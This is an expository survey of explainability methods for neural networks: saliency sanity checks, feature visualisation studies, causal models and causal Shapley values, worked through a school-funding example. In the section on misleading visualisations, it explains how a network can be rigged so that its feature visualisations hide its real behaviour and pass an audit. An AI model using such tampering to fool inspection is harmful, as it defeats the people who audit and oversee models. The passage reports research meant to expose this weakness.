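Randomising a trained network's weights erases what it has learned, so an explanation of what it has learned should then change a great deal. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into two tests.

For the model randomisation test, they replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working back to the input, and compared the saliency map after each step with the original. One of the networks was Inception v3, a large network for classifying photographs, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others as trained. For the data randomisation test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing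 on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | changed substantially in both tests |
| Grad-CAM | changed in both tests |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | hardly changed when the weights were random |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | still looked similar, but the signs of the scores were scrambled |

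With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of the network had been randomised. However, the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline. If the baseline is black, the photograph shows through whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying an image by random numbers instead of gradients, and found that the structure of the image still dominated.

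The maps that hardly changed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in brightness without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explained this resemblance for a one-layer convolutional network. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which filter positions around it are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter is random.

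A map that ignores a network's weights can't help anyone debug them. Suppose a hospital retrained a network on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the maps didn't change, they never contained any information about the link between scan and diagnosis. Guided Grad-CAM did best in the human studies by Selvaraju and colleagues. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map can ignore the weights and still reflect the architecture. VGG-16 and AlexNet have different architectures, so the workers who preferred VGG-16 may have been responding partly to that difference.

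### Objections to the randomisation tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the model randomisation test depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains one object, a faithful map and an edge map both highlight it, so they are hard to tell apart. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed this modified test, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

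This weakens the verdict on Guided Backpropagation, but the original results still apply to ordinary photographs, where its maps did not change. A method may pass in one setting and fail in another.

The test's result also depends on how similarity is measured. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on the HiT network and found different degrees of similarity with plain correlation and rank correlation, though the maps clearly changed as the weights became random. The paper infers that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That inference is too strong, because a map could depend on every weight in the network and still mark the wrong pixels. Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

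There are other reasons to be cautious about a single heatmap. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, cites earlier findings that imperceptible changes to an image can alter its saliency map. Even a stable and faithful map supports only a limited conclusion. A plain gradient map shows that small changes at the bright pixels would move the class score. A Grad-CAM map shows that feature maps active in the bright region raise the score, as far as a linear approximation holds. Neither shows which property of the region matters. A heatmap on a nurse's head would look the same whether the network used her hair, her face or her cap. To find out, someone has to change one of them and run the network again.

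### Activation maximisation and its noise problem

Feature visualisation looks more promising for this question, because the picture is supposed to contain the property. The standard technique, activation maximisation, adjusts the image while keeping the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training. The program starts from random noise, computes how changing each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats this many times.

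Simonyan and colleagues wrote the goal for a class as

maximise S(I) − λ‖I‖²

The second term penalises extreme pixel values, and λ sets its strength. The method maximises the raw class score rather than the class probability, because optimisation can also raise the probability by making other classes less likely.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe how, with no constraint or only a weak one, the image usually fills up with noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate the unit strongly but do not occur in real photographs. They don't fully understand why, but part of the cause seems to be that many layers skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

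The school model has a similar problem. Of the four combinations of income and funding in its table, a poor family with a well-funded school has the highest prediction, at 1.75. A search for the maximum would select this combination, even though no such family exists.

Researchers therefore add a constraint, known as regularisation, that favours more natural images. Olah and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

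- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They remove noise, but also suppress genuine edges.
- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns which survive these changes can build up. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees.
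- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second, generative model can produce. These are the most realistic, but a viewer can't be sure which parts come from the network under study and which from the generative model.

Each constraint makes the picture easier to read by adding something that activating the unit did not require. The extreme case is to drop the optimisation and look up the real photographs that activate the unit most. Olah and colleagues argue against relying on these alone, because they mix the cause of an activation with things that merely accompany it. A dog's eyes nearly always appear with its face, so photographs may not show which of the two activates the unit.

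Real photographs have the advantage of variety. One synthetic image suggested that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues generated several images and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and fur texture seemed a better explanation. Real photographs that activated the unit supported this explanation, and included one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single image could represent it properly.

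### Do synthetic images help people predict a unit?

If people understand what a unit responds to, they should be able to predict which photographs will activate it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception V1, the network that Olah and colleagues had studied. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated one feature map and nine that weakly activated it. The references were either synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method or real photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the feature map strongly.

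The 10 participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with real photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also nearly four seconds faster with photographs. In a follow-up with 23 people, the figures were 72% and 91% respectively. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants scored only slightly higher on feature maps chosen for their clear visualisations than on randomly chosen ones.

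The new photographs came from the extremes of each feature map's range, so 82% is closer to a best case than to ordinary use. One might also object that photographs have an advantage over synthetic images as hints about other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the goal is to explain how a network behaves on natural images, which seems right for most purposes.

Their experiment did not test the claim that synthetic images isolate causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task for that. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. In one copy the square hid the part that mattered most to the unit, and in the other it hid a part that mattered little. Participants chose the copy that still activated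 the unit more. The study used 323 crowd workers in all, with 50 in each of five conditions:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Real photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66–67% |

Having references of any kind made a statistically significant difference compared with having none, but the kind of reference did not. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants. Always picking the copy whose main object was less covered, without considering the unit, scored 63%. On this evidence, synthetic images help a little, but no more than photographs, even on the causal question for which they were supposed to be better. However, a fixed square may hide several relevant things at once, so a more precise way of editing the photographs might still reveal an advantage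 for synthetic images.

### Visualisations that mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose feature visualisations are unrelated to their normal behaviour. Suppose one unit responds to feathers and another to doughnuts. The researchers add a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from images under optimisation, which is easy because optimisation starts from noise. They then add a new unit that copies the feather unit if the classifier detects a photograph, and the doughnut unit if it doesn't. The new unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut.

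Geirhos and colleagues repeated the trick to shuffle the visualisations of the whole last layer of Inception V1 or turn them into the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different trick made all 512 units in one layer of another network look nearly the same, with no loss of accuracy. Both tricks require someone to tamper with the network, so they matter most immediately for audits, where a company that wanted to hide something could pass an inspection that relied on these pictures. Geirhos and colleagues do not know whether this will ever be a realistic threat.

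Their test of an ordinary Inception V1 is more relevant to everyday use. They fed the visualisation of each class back into the network and compared the activations in every layer with those from real photographs of that class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, so a synthetic cat was about as similar to a cat photograph as a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third. So the optimised image produces a high cat score largely through different processing from that of cat photographs. The test covers one network, one method and only the output units, but the meaning of those units is known for certain.

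Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what activation maximisation can show. At best, the method finds the inputs where a unit's activation is highest and lowest, but many functions share those two points and behave quite differently everywhere else. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a better prediction of the activation for a new photograph than the midpoint between the two extremes. It can't even guarantee a correct answer about which extreme the activation will be closer to. Such guarantees are possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

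This result describes the worst case. Trained networks are evidently not the worst case, since Borowski's participants scored 82% on real units, but nobody can tell from the picture alone how far a given unit is from it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with real examples. A viewer may conclude that the pictured pattern can activate the unit strongly. Any claim about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, especially ones that activate it moderately, is still a hypothesis to check against data.

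### Vision transformers and multimodal models

Both human studies of feature visualisation used Inception V1, a convolutional network. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention. *VITAL* (2025) compared methods for visualising whole classes and found that most produced images that were hard to interpret on transformers and on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Many of the images, including those from a method called MACO, consisted of highly repetitive patterns. Yet *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which favours MACO, presents it as a way to visualise both the outputs and the intermediate layers of vision transformers. *VITAL* reports that its own images are clearer, but that every method, including its own, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

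Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, also report success with intermediate layers, using one framework for both convolutional networks and transformers. They use the same optimisation to produce adversarial examples, which are images designed to fool a network. Activation maximisation images and adversarial examples are closely related, which is why regularisation is still necessary.

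Real examples also need some adjustment. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from early layers, and these features often responded to only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one. The whole photograph reveals very little about such a feature, so the paper shows the most strongly activating patches instead.

For multimodal models, which take in images and text together, a heatmap can mark the parts of an image that led to an answer. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model for the colour of a fire hydrant, and the heatmap for "red" fell on its red lower part and the heatmap for "yellow" on its yellow cap. *Saliency-R1* (2026) compares Grad-CAM, several attention-based methods and a new method of its own on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with about three billion parameters. One test removes the highlighted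 pixels from an image and measures how much less likely the model's original response becomes. A second adds those pixels to a blank image and measures how much more likely the response becomes. The tests used 1,000 images from each of three datasets, and the new method did as well as the others or better. On one set of captioned photographs, its deletion score beat the runner-up's by 5.5% with 5% of the pixels removed, but by only 2.6% with 30% removed.

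These margins are small, and the inventors of the winning method ran the comparison. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that such scores also depend on how large the removed pieces are and what replaces them. A blank canvas is unlike the images the model normally receives, so the ranking could change with a different replacement for the missing pixels.

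## What a causal claim about a model says

A causal claim is a claim about what would happen if something were different. Editing the cap out of a photograph of a nurse and running the network again is an experiment whose result supports such a claim. Causal inference studies how to state these claims exactly and what evidence they require. It is easy to make a causal claim about a trained model without specifying what changes (a number typed into the model or a fact in the world) or what the change affects (the prediction or the outcome the model is meant to predict).

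### Equations, arrows and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) gives the direct causes of each variable in one equation, with noise standing for everything left out. The school example needs three:

- parental income P is 0.5 or 1, at random;
- school funding is F = 2P³;
- the graduates' real salary is S = F − P².

The black box f uses the same formula as the last equation, but f is a prediction and S is what graduates earn.

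The equations work only from cause to effect. We can solve F = 2P³ for P, but giving a school more money does not make the parents richer. A causal graph shows these directions with an arrow from each cause to its direct effect, here from P to F, P to S and F to S. An intervention, written do(F = 2), replaces the equation for F with the value 2 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Funding then no longer depends on income, as when a government gives every school the same budget.

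Funding is a mediator between parental income and salary, because part of the effect of parental income passes through it. Parental income is a confounder of funding and salary, a common cause that makes the two vary together. Graduates of well-funded schools earn 1 and other graduates earn 0. But raising a school's funding from 0.25 to 2 without changing parental income raises salaries by 1.75. The gap of 1 understates this effect because students at well-funded schools have richer parents, and in this example higher parental income directly lowers salary.

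An SCM is a set of assumptions, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats whether they match reality as a separate and difficult question.

### The ladder of causation

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels, often called the ladder of causation:

- Association, P(y | x): what does seeing X = x reveal about Y? From its sales records, a shop can learn that customers who buy toothpaste often buy floss.
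- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): what happens to Y if someone sets X to x? The same records can't settle what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because customers may have behaved differently when prices rose in the past.
- Counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′): given that X was x′ and Y was y′, what would Y have been if X had been x? Joe has two years of college and a certain salary, and we ask what he would earn if he had finished.

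In the school example, suppose we learn only that a family's school has funding of 2. Such schools have only richer parents, so P must be 1 and the expected prediction is 1. Now suppose a government sets funding to 2 everywhere. Half of the parents still have an income of 0.5, so the prediction is 1.75 for them and 1 for the rest, and the expected prediction is 1.375.

The second calculation relies on the arrow from income to funding, and data on income and funding alone can't establish its direction. The data would look the same if funding determined income, or if the wealth of the district determined both:

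| What produced the data | Expected f on seeing F = 2 | Expected f after do(F = 2) | Expected f after do(P = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income determines funding | 1 | 1.375 | 1 |
| Funding determines income | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| A common cause determines both | 1 | 1.375 | 0.125 |

No two of these worlds agree on both interventions, and such disagreement is normal. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, call the three levels Pearl's hierarchy. They prove, as summarised in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), that for almost all SCMs, observational data do not determine the answers at the higher levels.

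Experiments do not settle counterfactuals either. Suppose that in a trial, half of the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The trial would have the same result in both cases, but only in the second would a patient who took the drug and recovered have recovered because of it. As Pearl says, nobody can rerun the experiment on the same people without the drug.

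With an SCM, we can calculate a counterfactual in three steps. Loftus and colleagues include noise in their funding equation, with a standard deviation of 0.2. For a family with an income of 0.5 whose school has funding of 0.45, f predicts 0.2. The counterfactual question is what f would have predicted if the parents' income had been 1.

1. Abduction: infer the noise from what happened. Income accounts for funding of 0.25, so the school gets 0.2 more than expected.
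2. Action: set P to 1.
3. Prediction: recalculate everything that depends on P, keeping the same noise. Funding becomes 2 + 0.2 = 2.2, and the prediction becomes 2.2 − 1 = 1.2.

The average prediction after do(P = 1) is 1, but this family's figure is higher because its school would still have the extra 0.2. Many methods called "counterfactual explanations" skip these steps and look for an altered input that changes the decision. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) argues that such explanations are not counterfactuals in Pearl's sense.

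The same levels apply inside a network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, consider language models that refuse harmful requests. If researchers can predict refusals from the activations in some layer, they have found only an association, since an earlier layer might affect both those activations and the refusal. If they change the activations and the model refuses more often, they have evidence of an effect on the prompts they tested, but not evidence that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. Researchers can also rerun a network on the same prompt with one thing changed, which they can't do with a patient. Joshi and colleagues accept the result as evidence about that run, but not about other prompts. They complain that researchers often describe associations in the language of interventions or counterfactuals.

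### Input, prediction and real outcome

"Income raises the salary" could be a claim about any of three effects:

- The effect of an input on the prediction. Someone types a different income into the model and leaves the funding figure as it is.
- The effect of a change in the world on the prediction. The parents' income changes, funding responds, and the model receives both new values.
- The effect of a change in the world on the real outcome, which here is what graduates earn.

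To see how far these can come apart, compare f with g = 2P − 1, the formula that matched f on both real kinds of family in the LIME example. The table starts from the poorer family:

| What we measure | Income rises from 0.5 to 1 | Funding rises from 0.25 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of f, only that input changes | −0.75 | +1.75 |
| Prediction of f, the world responds | +1 | +1.75 |
| Prediction of g, only that input changes | +1 | 0 |
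| Prediction of g, the world responds | +1 | 0 |
| Real salary, the world responds | +1 | +1.75 |

"Funding has no influence on the prediction" explains g perfectly, but it is worthless as advice on school budgets, because more funding would raise actual salaries by 1.75. Testing g on more families would not reveal the problem, because g predicts correctly for every existing family. *Null importance* (2026) recommends stating what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. Doing so here shows that funding is irrelevant to g's prediction but not to the salary.

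Blöbaum and Shimizu (2017), in *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction*, distinguish effects on a model's prediction from effects on the real outcome by adding the prediction to the causal graph as a separate variable, with an arrow from every input. These arrows can point in the opposite direction to real-world causation. An infection causes fever, but in a model that predicts infections from temperature, the arrow runs from the fever to the predicted infection. Cooling the patient therefore changes the prediction without curing the infection.

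The effects can also have opposite signs. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, on data from their version of the school example. The forest's salary predictions rose with income when funding stayed fixed, whereas real salaries would fall.

*Comment on "Statistical Modeling"* (2021) presents an untested suspicion that people commonly read feature importance as causal importance. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes how this happens in business research. Researchers take a statement about how the prediction varies with a feature and treat it as a statement about how the outcome varies with that feature, usually without mentioning the shift.

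The shift is sometimes legitimate. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), a partial dependence plot shows a feature's average causal effect on the outcome if the model performs well and the remaining features are a valid adjustment set. Holding the features in such a set fixed removes confounding without blocking part of the effect. This condition holds for funding, because the remaining feature is income, the confounder. It fails for income, since funding is a mediator and holding it fixed hides part of the effect. The model must also perform well on the combinations that the plot uses, such as poor families with well-funded schools, and g does not.

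The choice of model matters even when nobody is interested in the model itself. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) used Shapley values to try to identify important genes. One kind of Shapley value recovered more of the true features from a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes than from one that gives weight to only a few.

Each target needs different information. Measuring how an input affects the prediction requires only querying the model. Finding how a change in the world affects the prediction also requires a causal model of the inputs, which causal Shapley values and causal dependence plots both use. Finding the effect on the real outcome requires causal knowledge about the outcome, but no predictive model. Flaxman and colleagues target this last effect directly, defining a feature's effect as the change in the outcome when someone moves the feature from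 one standard deviation below its mean to one above, divided by the outcome's standard deviation. In the school example, this gives 2 for income and 3.5 for funding.

### Karimi's six questions

The claim that all explanation is causal comes in its strongest form from Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*. Many researchers blame the field's disagreements on the lack of a ground truth for explanations. Karimi replies that a ground truth exists, namely the true causal model of the system, and that the field has hardly tried to find it. He reduces XAI to six questions:

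1. What explains the distribution of the data?
2. What underlying factors generate the data?
3. How does the model transform inputs into outputs?
4. How do the model's internal mechanisms work?
5. Why does the model make a specific decision for a given input?
6. Why would the decision differ if the input had been different?

He assigns the six questions in order to the levels of the ladder, two per level, and defines an answer as accurate and complete if it matches what the true SCM implies. He then offers two theorems, which state that the true SCM is sufficient and necessary for answering all six questions.

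The equations and the distribution of the noise together determine the distribution of the data, the result of any intervention and, through abduction, action and prediction, any counterfactual. Given Karimi's definition of a correct answer, their sufficiency is therefore close to true by definition.

The theorem also assumes no unmeasured confounders. A complete SCM could represent hidden causes in its noise, so the assumption matters more for learning the SCM from data than for the theorem. It is harmless if the features are the model's own inputs, since nothing else directly affects a deterministic model's prediction. But Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser point out in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* that it fails for larger features that people find more useful than pixels. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, for example, a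 photograph's location affects both whether it contains a wolf and whether it contains snow, so a study that recorded only the animals would attribute the snow's effect to the wolf.

### Is the true causal model necessary?

According to the necessity theorem, an SCM that differs from the true one in any equation, or in its noise, gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions. Just before the theorem, Karimi assumes that any two different SCMs in the class under consideration give different answers to at least one of the six. The theorem follows immediately from this assumption, which already includes most of the conclusion.

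Karimi defends the assumption by arguing that two SCMs that fit the same data but differ in the direction of an arrow will predict different results from an intervention on it. The three school worlds support his argument. More generally, *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) notes that agreement at a lower level of the ladder does not usually imply agreement at a higher one, so higher-level questions can distinguish SCMs that lower-level ones can't.

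But some SCMs differ only in how they are written. We can write the noise in school funding as U, with a standard deviation of 0.2, or as 0.2V, where V has a standard deviation of 1. This changes both the equation and the noise distribution, but the answers stay the same at every level. Karimi could fix this by counting such pairs as one model.

A more serious problem is that even if answering all six questions requires the true SCM, some of them can be answered without it. To find out how f transforms inputs into outputs, an auditor can enter any combination of income and funding and read off the prediction. She gets the same results whether income determines funding or funding determines income, so she needs no causal model of the world.

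Karimi says that questions 3 and 4 concern the model's own SCM, but his theorems are about a single SCM, that of the process that generates the data. In the proof, he includes hidden common causes and reverse causation among the obstacles to answering question 3. These can make it hard to learn how income affects real salaries, but a model's prediction cannot change the income that someone typed in. The SCM of a network's computation is the network itself, which its owner already has but still can't follow.

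Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, doubts that explanations of a model's outputs are causal. In his view, a machine-learning model is a mathematical object. The computer that runs it contains physical causes and effects, but if a chip fails and the wrong number appears, the computer has run the model incorrectly and the model itself has not changed. An explanation needs only that a different input would have given a different output. Buijsman accepts that the easiest way to check this is to run the program on the other input, so the dispute makes little difference to an engineer. But his view counts against the necessity claim, because it implies that some of Karimi's questions have good answers that are not causal.

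Karimi anticipates some of these objections. He calls the theorems a "normative ideal" and compares the true SCM to the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest error rate possible in principle. Hardly anyone has that classifier, but it defines what people building classifiers try to approximate. The comparison is only partly convincing. We can tell which of two classifiers is closer to the optimum by counting their errors on new cases, even if we don't know the optimum. Claims about how a model responds to its inputs can be checked in a similar way, and claims about interventions in the world can be checked by experiment, which takes more effort. A counterfactual about one person can't be checked directly, so it is hard to know whether a new method has come any closer to the ideal.

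Karimi also admits that he may be replacing one hard problem with another. He would rather face it openly than keep inventing methods that nobody can judge. He argues that even partial causal knowledge is valuable, because a change in circumstances usually alters one mechanism and leaves the others the same. The school example supports this. If the government gives every school funding of 1, the old funding equation no longer applies but the salary equation still does. Children of poorer parents now earn 0.75 and children of richer parents earn 0. The model f predicts this correctly, whereas g still predicts 0 and 1.

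Finally, he concedes that correlation-based explanations may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the causal knowledge users need depends on their aim. This seems right, but it is a much weaker position than the necessity theorem suggests.

Afroogh and colleagues argue that causal methods do not "fix" XAI, because the conditions for a causal claim are often hard to meet in deep learning. They also argue that attributions can at best suggest hypotheses. Their criticism is fair for claims about the world but too harsh for claims about the model, because changing an input and running the model again is already a controlled experiment.

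### The limits of causal discovery

Causal discovery is the attempt to infer a causal graph from data. Suppose X affects Z and Z affects Y. Then X and Y vary together, but the association disappears among cases with the same Z. The same happens if Z is a common cause of X and Y, so this pattern can't distinguish the two graphs. But if X and Y are separate causes of Z, they are unrelated overall and become related among cases with the same Z. The PC algorithm, a standard method, uses this third pattern to find the direction of some arrows. (Karimi mistakenly lists this structure among those that produce an association between X and Y.)

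Causal discovery algorithms often leave some arrows without a direction. Loftus and colleagues ran the PC algorithm on a well-known breast cancer dataset, and it could not determine whether the size of the cells affects their shape or the reverse, so they had to examine the different graphs consistent with this result. In the school example, every variable has an arrow to or from every other, so an algorithm has no missing association to find. Pearl uses a graph of the same shape to illustrate that some causal assumptions have no testable implications, so the data can neither support nor refute them.

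The methods also need assumptions of their own. Many assume that there are no hidden common causes. They also assume that effects do not happen to cancel out. If school funding were P² plus noise, the benefit of better funding would exactly offset the direct harm of a higher income. Income and salary would then be unrelated in the data, even though income affects salary in two ways. (The technical name for this second assumption is "faithfulness", which has nothing to do with the faithfulness of an explanation.)

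The number of possible graphs is another obstacle. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, and ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Finding the best graph is computationally hard in general, and reliable results require a lot of data.

Experiments and knowledge of the subject can rule out some graphs. For cases where doubt remains, *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI*, a thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, develops a way to calculate approximate bounds on counterfactuals from a partly specified causal model. A range can be much less informative than a single number. In the school example, the average prediction is now 0.5. Setting every family's income to 1 would change the average to 1 if income determines funding and to 0.125 if it does not, so without knowing the graph we can't say whether the average would rise or fall.

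## Feature scores that use a causal model

To calculate a Shapley value, we have to choose how to fill in the features treated as unknown. Suppose we know only the income of the family with P = 1 and F = 2. We could draw the school's funding from all schools, or only from schools whose parents have that income. We could also use a causal model to work out what the funding would be if someone set the income to 1. This family's prediction exceeds the mean by 0.5, and each choice defines a different value function, which divides that 0.5 differently between the features.

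### Three value functions

Let x_S be the values of the known features and X_R the remaining features. The three value functions are:

- marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], where the remaining features keep their overall distribution;
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S], where they have the distribution found among cases with the known values;
- causal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S)], where they have the distribution that would result from setting the known features to these values.

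All three give 0.5 when we know neither feature and 1 when we know both. They differ when we know only one:

| Value function | Only P = 1 known | Only F = 2 known | Score of P | Score of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.125 | 1.375 | −0.375 | 0.875 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal | 1 | 1.375 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |

The causal row matches the conditional row for income, which affects funding, and the marginal row for funding, which does not affect income.

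### The argument for marginal sampling

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal value function is already the causal one. They distinguish the true features of a case, such as what the parents earn, from the model's inputs, such as the number typed into the income field. Only the inputs directly affect the prediction. Typing a different income does not change the funding field, however closely income and funding are linked in the world. An intervention on some inputs therefore leaves the others with their usual distribution, as the marginal value function assumes, so no causal graph of the world is needed.

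They object to the conditional value function mainly because it can give credit to a feature the model ignores. The model g = 2P − 1 from the previous section does not use funding. But anyone who learns that F = 2 can infer that P = 1, so the conditional scores for g are 0.25 for income and 0.25 for funding. The marginal scores are 0.5 and 0. The conditional scores are consistent with Shapley's guarantee that a feature which contributes nothing scores zero, because the guarantee applies to the value function. Learning the funding changes the conditional value function, even though changing the funding would not change g.

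The conditional scores for g are also the same as those for f, because the two models give the same output for every family that exists. An auditor can't tell from these scores whether a model uses school funding.

Lundberg and Lee had used the marginal value function only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right, and that attempts to "improve" it make the scores worse. They support this with experiments on linear models, some fitted to smartphone sensor data. They took each feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and marginal scores came much closer to this than conditional ones. But for a linear model, that product is itself the marginal Shapley value. The experiments therefore measure how far the conditional scores are from the marginal ones, and the case for preferring marginal scores rests on the argument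 about inputs.

### True to the model or true to the data

The argument is convincing if the question is how the model uses its inputs. The main objection to marginal sampling is that it relies on predictions for families that never occur, such as poor families with well-funded schools. A model trained only on real families may make arbitrary predictions for these. The models f and g are equally accurate on real families, but their marginal scores for income are −0.375 and 0.5. The whole difference comes from their predictions for families that never occur.

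The 2020 paper *True to the Model or True to the Data?* describes the choice between marginal and conditional scores. Marginal scores are true to the model, in that they show which inputs it responds to. Conditional scores, which are true to the data, measure how much learning a feature's value would change our expectation of the prediction. In the school example, knowing either feature is enough to know the prediction, so conditional scores give both equal credit. The scores would be the same if funding determined income, so they are not causal claims about the world.

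### Letting causes go first

Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, add causal knowledge by allowing unequal weights on the feature orders in the Shapley average. A user can then include only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. The method still uses the conditional value function.

In the school example, this means revealing income first, which raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1. Revealing funding then changes nothing, because income determines it exactly, so income scores 0.5 and funding scores 0. Each score measures how much a feature adds to what its causes already implied. If funding also had some noise, and this family's school received 2.2 instead of the expected 2, the prediction would be 1.2. Income would still score 0.5, and funding would score 0.2 for the unexpected part.

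Frye and colleagues drop symmetry, the rule that two features get equal scores if they contribute equally to the value function. They think the rule can hide known causal relationships.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) keeps equal weights for all feature orders but uses the causal value function. Each time a feature is set, the method splits the change in the expected prediction into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect comes from putting the new value into the model while keeping the distribution of the remaining features the same. The indirect effect comes from then letting that distribution change in response.

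For the family with P = 1 and F = 2, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Set income first. With funding still at its usual distribution, the expected prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.125, a direct effect of −0.375. Funding then responds and rises to 2, which takes the prediction to 1, an indirect effect of 0.875.
2. Set income second. Funding is already fixed at 2, so only the direct effect of −0.375 remains.
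3. Average the two orders. Income has a direct part of −0.375 and an indirect part of 0.4375, which add up to 0.0625.

Funding has no effect on income, so its score is entirely direct. The score is 0.875 if funding comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 0.4375.

A causal Shapley value measures how much the expected prediction would change if someone set the feature in the world, averaged over which other features they had already set. The total of 0.0625 for income is hard to use by itself because it averages a gain of 0.5, when funding can respond, and a loss of 0.375, when it can't. The split into direct and indirect parts is more informative, because it shows that income lowers the prediction directly and raises it through funding.

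Heskes and colleagues reject the separation between true features and inputs. They object that marginal scores measure only direct effects, so the score is zero for a root cause, such as a genetic marker, that acts entirely through other features. Suppose a model used only funding and predicted (F − 0.25)/1.75. Income's marginal score would be 0, but its causal score would be 0.25, all of it indirect. Both scores are correct, because the marginal score describes how an input affects the prediction, while the causal score describes the effect of a change in the world.

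Heskes and colleagues give an example using bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012, and assume that the season affects the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C, which is low for October and high for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Marginal scores were nearly the same for both predictions and attributed them mainly to temperature. Asymmetric scores attributed them mostly to the season, and causal scores gave credit to both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the causal version the most natural, but there is no correct answer to compare it with, and they say user studies are still needed.

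### Scores for arrows

A single number for income hides the fact that it has two opposite effects. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, therefore give scores to the arrows of the causal graph instead of to the features. In the school example there are three arrows: from income to the prediction, from income to funding, and from funding to the prediction. Compared with the average family, the scores are:

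| Arrow | Score |
|---|---|
| Income → prediction | −0.375 |
| Income → funding | 0.875 |
| Funding → prediction | 0.875 |

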